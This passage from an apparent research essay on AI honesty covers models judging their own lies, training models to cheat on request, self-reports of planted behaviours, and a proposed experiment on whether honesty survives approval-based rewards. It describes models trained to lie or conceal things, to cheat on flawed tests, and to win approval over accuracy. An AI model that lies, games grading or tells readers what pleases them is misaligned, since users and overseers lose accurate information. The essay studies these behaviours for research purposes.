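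Lying in an answer did not always carry over to a model's judgment of that answer, however. Wang and colleagues showed models transcripts of the models' own answers and asked them to score how likely each was to contain a falsehood. Given one lie and one honest answer, the models gave the lie the higher score 82% of the time on average, although three of the five settings involved a model trained to lie or conceal something. Honesty training raised this to 88%. The researchers had not tried to train models to defend a lie consistently, so a developer can't assume that every dishonest model would reveal its lies this way.

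*Spilling the Beans* cites several 2025 papers reporting that telling a model to show a bad trait during training can make it show the trait less afterwards. The likely reason is that a model told to cheat on a flawed test learns to cheat on request, and is less likely to learn to cheat in general. But developers can use this method only for bad behaviour that they expect, and flaws in grading are most dangerous when nobody has noticed them.

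### The experiment that is still missing

No published experiment appears to have trained a model to be truthful about checkable facts and then measured its forecasts, its advice or its explanations of its decisions. *Spilling the Beans* comes closest for self-reports, but its model could read the answer in its instructions.

Two 2026 papers tested models' reports of what training had put into them, without first training the models on checkable facts. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* trained models to make choices according to randomly generated preferences, then asked them what those preferences were. A model with 32 billion parameters came to describe its preferences well, with a faithfulness score of 0.83, though it was never trained to describe them. An earlier version from the same training run chose nearly as well but described its preferences much less faithfully. Models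 with 4 and 8 billion parameters also chose well, but their faithfulness scores were below zero.

*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a small added component trained to make a model report behaviours planted in it, such as switching into French. The component succeeded on 66% of prompts on average, against 39% for a rival method. In both papers, researchers know the truth because they planted it, so they can grade statements they otherwise couldn't check.

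The missing experiment could do the same with the investment memo. It needs four groups of models that differ only in what training rewards.

| Group | Checked claims (revenue, citations, code) | Unchecked claims (reasons, forecasts, advice) |
|---|---|---|
| A | No reward | No reward |
| B | Rewarded against an answer key | No reward |
| C | No reward | Rewarded when a reader finds them convincing |
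| D | Rewarded against an answer key | Rewarded when a reader finds them convincing |

Each model would then write memos for which the researchers secretly hold the answers. They would log which filings it opened and plant preferences in it beforehand, so they would know how heavily it weighed cost. The model would forecast events that happened after its training text ends, so the outcomes would already be known. For the recommendation, the researchers would run each model twice on the same documents, once with a sponsor or a hopeful user and once without.

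If the models in group B are more honest than those in A, honesty spreads when nothing in training works against it. The comparison between C and D matters more for the market, because developers train on people's reactions to answers that nobody has checked. If the answer key helps B but not D, that would show that honesty spreads only until the model earns more reward by winning approval. Rewarding the models in B and D for stating what they represent as true, rather than what the key lists as correct, would test whether the control result from GPT-4.1 holds for advice and forecasts.

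The main obstacle is the number of training runs needed. If honesty varies from run to run as much as it did in Feng and colleagues' smaller model, each group needs about 56 runs to give an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference, or 224 in all. With a penalty on drift that halves the variation, about 13 per group would be enough, or 52 in all. That is feasible with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, but no developer will train its flagship model 52 times, so researchers would still have to extrapolate from small models to the ones customers use.
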